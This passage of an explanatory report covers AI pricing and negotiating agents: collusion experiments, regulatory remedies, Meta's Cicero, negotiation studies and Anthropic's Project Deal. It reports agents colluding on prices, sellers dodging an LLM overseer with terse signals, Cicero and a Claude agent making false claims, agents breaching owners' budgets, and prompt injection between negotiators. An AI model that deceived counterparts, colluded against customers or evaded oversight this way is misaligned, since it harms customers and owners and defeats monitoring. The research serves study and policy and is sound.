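| Measure | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | $1.33 | 0 of 7 |

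The simulation deducted damages from the profit it reported to each agent. In each period, the damages equaled the seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by the chance that a regulator would detect it. The agents did not have the formula. By the end, the deduction averaged only about 5% of profit, yet prices were close to the competitive level. However, the simulated regulator knew the competitive price exactly, whereas a real one would have to estimate it while costs and demand kept changing.

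The extra seller chose random prices around $1.47 and pushed the other two sellers' prices below the competitive price for a three-seller market, about $1.38. This supports the traditional remedy of keeping markets open to new competitors, although a regulator can't simply add a petrol station to every town.

Instructing AI agents not to collude has had inconsistent results. It worked well on GPT-5-mini. But Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while enforcement from outside the agent did. A regulator would also struggle to check which prompt a company was using.

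### Limiting data and auditing agents

The RealPage settlement restricts private data. Restricting data has some experimental support, since prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one of two agents could not see the other's past prices. But the agents in most pricing experiments needed only each other's public prices to keep prices high, and hiding those would also make it harder for customers to compare shops.

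Regulators could instead audit how an agent behaves. Tran and Yu's test requires a copy of the agent and a realistic simulated market, so a regulator would need the seller's or supplier's cooperation. A supplier that knew the test could also train its agent to pass. Another method, which Cao and Hu attribute to Hartline and colleagues, uses records of real prices to check whether the seller could have earned more by pricing differently. This method needs no copy of the agent, but it could also flag an agent that had misread its market without colluding.

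Developers could run such tests before selling a pricing agent, and the training results give them a reason to. An agent trained against an aggressive competitor sometimes learned to enforce high prices alongside copies of itself, without being trained to collude. An agent trained against its own copies set a price close to the competitive one, but only by learning a fixed markup that would be wrong if costs changed much.

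Lawmakers could also make sellers liable for what their agents do, even when the sellers have no agreement, but they would have to decide which seller to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents did the most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which undercut them by a few cents and took their customers. A rule that punished whoever raised the price first would miss the sellers who profited most.

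## AI agents that bargain and coordinate by message

Pricing agents that never communicate can only react to each other's prices. Agents that exchange messages can also make offers, promise something in return, threaten to walk away and share what they know. This helps them find deals that suit both owners, but it also lets them agree to act against people outside the conversation, such as the customers of two competing sellers.

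Messages take almost no effort to send and may be false, so a receiver needs a reason to believe them. In an ordinary sale, the buyer has some protection because they can refuse to pay until the goods arrive. When nothing enforces a promise, the receiver has to judge whether the sender will still have a reason to keep it later.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. They need allies to do well, but the rules let them break promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a November 2022 paper by researchers at Meta, presented Cicero, an AI system that could play the full game.

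Cicero combined a planning system with a language model. The planning system used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, then chose a move for Cicero and a move to suggest to the player it was messaging. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 online games, wrote a message that fitted those moves. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. The planning system ran again as the conversation continued and could change the plan.

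Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its success may owe more to good tactics than to good diplomacy. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games with people and concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) that Cicero won through strategy and was still limited in its ability to persuade and deceive.

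Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest, because they had designed it to write messages that matched its planned moves. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024). In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England there. In another, Cicero was offline for ten minutes and then told a player it had been on the phone with "my gf".

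A system that states its plan truthfully and later changes it will break promises that were accurate when made. This could explain some of Cicero's betrayals. It doesn't explain Cicero's claim about a girlfriend, and it fits poorly with the promise to England, which came after the agreement with Germany. Diplomacy players accept that others will mislead them, but someone who sends an agent to buy a sofa may not have accepted this.

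### Warm and dominant negotiators

Businesses already delegate some negotiations to AI. In 2022, Walmart began using software from the firm Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that were too numerous for its staff to handle. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents are now closing deals in large numbers, and that companies are still deciding how much authority to give them.

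In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held an international competition to learn which instructions work best for negotiating agents. The 253 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. In one scenario, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair, so one side could gain only at the other's expense. In the others, a landlord bargained with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate over several issues at once, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares little about the moving date can accept the landlord's preferred date in return for a lower rent.

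The researchers had an LLM score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals more often and earned more points overall in the negotiations with several issues. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more. Warmth therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing breakdowns. Participants wrote their own instructions, so the warm ones may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they were written.

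Vaccaro and colleagues also found that prompt injection, which means sending text that the other agent mistakes for instructions it should follow, could be effective. A human buyer would ignore a letter in which the seller ordered them to accept the asking price.

### How a weaker agent costs its owner money

Suppose someone will pay up to $1,000 for a used piano, and its owner will accept anything above $600. Any price in between leaves both better off and divides a $400 gain between them. Two evenly matched agents might settle at $800, which gives each side $200 of the gain.

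Suppose the buyer's agent is weaker, concedes too early and pays $900. The price is only 12.5% higher, but the buyer's gain has halved to $100. The agent can truthfully report that it bought the piano for $100 less than the limit. The buyer never learns that an $800 deal was possible, and the seller's agent has no reason to reveal that it would have accepted $600.

One source of bargaining power is patience. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. The side that makes the first offer gets this share of the gain:

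share = (1 − δ₁) ÷ (1 − δ₁ × δ₂)

Here δ₁ is the responder's discount factor and δ₂ is that of the side making the first offer. If the buyer's agent goes first and both discount factors are 0.9, the buyer gets about 53% of the $400 and the piano costs $789. If the seller's agent has a discount factor of only 0.8, the buyer gets 71% and the price falls to $714. The seller loses this $75 even if they were in no hurry and the impatience came only from the agent's instructions.

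Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested such instructions in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller, so Rubinstein's formula does not apply exactly. The patience written into the prompt was still the strongest influence on how the agents divided the gain, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. The best setting differed between buyers and sellers and from one model to another, so telling an agent to be more patient won't always help its owner.

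The price agents agree on also depends on which models are bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and homes. They used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself as the baseline, then replaced either the buyer or the seller with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. The comparison covers only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

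These percentages are shares of the price, so the percentage effect on profit can be much larger. A shop that pays $80 for an item and normally sells it for $100 makes $20. If its agent accepts 14% less, the shop makes $6.

Some agents also broke their owners' limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7% and 0.5%. Several models revealed the buyer's budget although their instructions discouraged it, and then paid more than the list price. A seller that learns the budget can raise its price to match. Newer models may make fewer of these errors than the older ones in this experiment, but owners of good agents can still get better deals than owners of poor ones.

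### Trading real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them for a week in December 2025. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

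The researchers ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when the seller had an Opus agent and $38 when the seller had a Haiku agent.

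Participants barely noticed the difference, rating the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. A few dollars may also have mattered little to people given $100 to take part. Owners might be more alert to a loss on a car, but to recognize it they would still need to know what a better agent would have achieved.

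Another problem was that the agents had too little information about their owners' tastes. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to exchange books after a five-minute chat about their tastes. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agents put 61% of the possible pairs in the same order as their owner did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that the market fell short mainly because of this missing information, not because the agents traded badly.

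The experiments disagree about how much instructions matter. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers adjusted for higher asking prices. In *Project Swap*, too, the model mattered more than the instructions. But telling an agent to be aggressive only asks for a bargaining style, whereas Liang and Xu changed how much the agent was supposed to lose by delaying. In the international competition, every agent used the same model, so only the instructions could make a difference. An owner who buys a better model could still lose money because of one badly chosen line in its prompt.

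### Sellers that can message one another

Bargaining agents can also collude against the other side of the market. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, studied a market in which buyers and sellers both post offers, as on a stock exchange. Each lot of metal was worth $100 to each of five buyers and cost each of five sellers $80. They traded when a buyer's bid met or exceeded a seller's asking price, at the midpoint of the two prices. The researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Each session lasted 30 rounds.

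In most conditions, the sellers could send one another a message every round. Their instructions were to maximise profit, with no suggestion of using messages to collude. Even so, in one session a seller proposed that everyone "hold firm on higher asks". The table shows the results when all the agents ran on GPT-4.1.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
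| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from a chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Another LLM read each seller's private reasoning and rated its attempts to coordinate from 1 to 4. Agrawal and colleagues report average ratings, not the share of sessions in which sellers coordinated. The ratings were significantly higher when sellers could communicate, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and moved closer together. The effect on trade prices is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals with and without messages overlap.

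Coordination did not increase the sellers' earnings. If each had sold one lot in every round at $90, together they would have earned $1,500. They earned less than half of that in every condition, and messages lowered their total further because they held out for high prices and missed trades. Buyers missed those trades too, so a cartel can harm its customers even when it coordinates too poorly to benefit its members.

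In a separate set of sessions with a mixture of buyers, GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and traded at a higher average price ($91.44, compared with $88.63). Groups that combined the two models traded at $89.37 and made the highest profit of the three, $638, although these differences could be due to chance.

The overseer was another LLM that read the sellers' messages. The sellers knew that they could lose their licences for colluding. If the overseer gave their messages the highest rating for collusion, the researchers limited them to five characters per message. Some then sent "wait" or a downward arrow. Oversight still lowered prices, but it had almost no effect when the sellers also received a message from their chief executive, who threatened to decommission any agent that did not keep healthy profit margins and said that the company was tracking the average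 price of its trades. An agent could meet that target on its own by refusing to sell cheaply, so the high prices under pressure are weaker evidence of collusion than they seem.

An informal report on an online forum describes more blatant price-fixing. In each eight-round auction, three buyers and three sellers could message one another privately. Some sellers proposed minimum prices or took turns winning the best bid. The agents were instructed to maximise total profit, with no mention of coordination. Each was also told that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled strategy and risk checks, which may have discouraged the agents from considering whether their actions were legal.

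OpenAI's o3 model rated each game for illegality. The share of games rated at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% with Grok 3 to 75% with Grok 4. These figures are only suggestive, because they depend on the judgement of one model, which also rated games it had played, and the report does not compare prices with those in games without messages.

Other experiments found similar behaviour. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers took turns raising their prices and following one another, and in a second experiment the agents agreed to fix prices from the start. But an agreement may be fragile if nobody enforces it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* tested pairs of small models that traded in a simulated market and could send each other short messages. In one of four runs, 71% of messages proposed acting together, but no message in any run contained words such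 as "punish", "retaliate" or "betray".

Messages could make a cartel easier to prosecute because they can serve as evidence of an agreement. Courts would still have to decide whether a business had agreed to anything if it only told its agent to make money and never read the messages.

### Who gains when agents bargain

Agents can make it worthwhile to pursue deals that would otherwise take too much time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that people choosing an agent will weigh the quality of its decisions against the effort it saves. A busy seller might reasonably accept $5 less for a lamp to avoid an evening of haggling. In *Project Deal*, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

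Delegating negotiation to an AI agent may also help people who don't use one. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied 243 people who negotiated in groups with an adviser that suggested offers, a coach, or a delegate that acted alone. Groups gained most in total with the delegate, which tended to make deals that also benefited people without AI help. With the adviser or coach, people often ignored or changed good suggestions, but they still preferred the adviser. These results are a reason to design delegates that people are willing to use, although the larger total gain may not be shared fairly.

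People who negotiate badly have the most to gain from a good agent and the most to lose if only wealthy people can afford one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: giving everyone a basic agent, and certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Certification would protect weak agents but also cut them off from many possible deals. The paper adds that agents could also reduce the power imbalance between online platforms and their users.

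Sharing more information does not reliably help either. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared agents with and without full information. In a trading task, full information lowered the gains of GPT-6 Sol and raised those of GPT-6 Luna. In bargaining, it led Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 to make more balanced offers but reach less balanced outcomes.

Separate agents can also do badly when their owners want to cooperate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested four simulated settings, including a group food order and a shared budget. In all four, groups did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them. A designated leader and clear priorities helped with the budget, and stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food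 orders.

### What an owner must know and be able to undo

People already let lawyers and estate agents negotiate for them without reading every letter, and the result can still be their own choice. A client usually knows whom the lawyer represents, can give instructions and must approve a settlement. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they represent a client without crushing the other side.

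Before a bargaining agent starts, its owner should likewise know what it is trying to achieve, how much it may spend, what it may reveal, whether its supplier earns money from the other side, and roughly how good it is. An agent's skill is easier to judge than a human negotiator's because a supplier can rerun the same negotiation with a stronger model, as *Project Deal* did. A buyer who learned that a better agent usually gets the piano for $800 could decide whether the cheaper agent was worth using.

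After an agent negotiates, its owner needs a record of what it promised and claimed on their behalf. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, a Claude agent made up a story about being busy moving into a new home. A made-up claim about a car's brakes could be harmful.

Owners also need a chance to cancel deals. One participant in *Project Deal* ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned, because the agents did not ask for approval. Anthropic says people shouldn't use agents this way in the real world. *Choose Your Agent* suggests a veto window, a short period for the owner to reject a deal. This might preserve more of the benefit than letting people rewrite every offer.

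A veto can hurt the other side, however, because a buyer could use the window to keep shopping while the seller turns other people away. An hour might be enough for a snowboard, while a car could justify several days. Someone whose agent makes hundreds of small purchases would also soon approve them without looking, so it would make more sense to require approval only for expensive, unusual or irreversible deals.

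Even a well-informed owner can consent only for themselves. If two sellers read their agents' messages and approve a plan to keep prices high, they have chosen that plan, but their customers have had no chance to refuse it.
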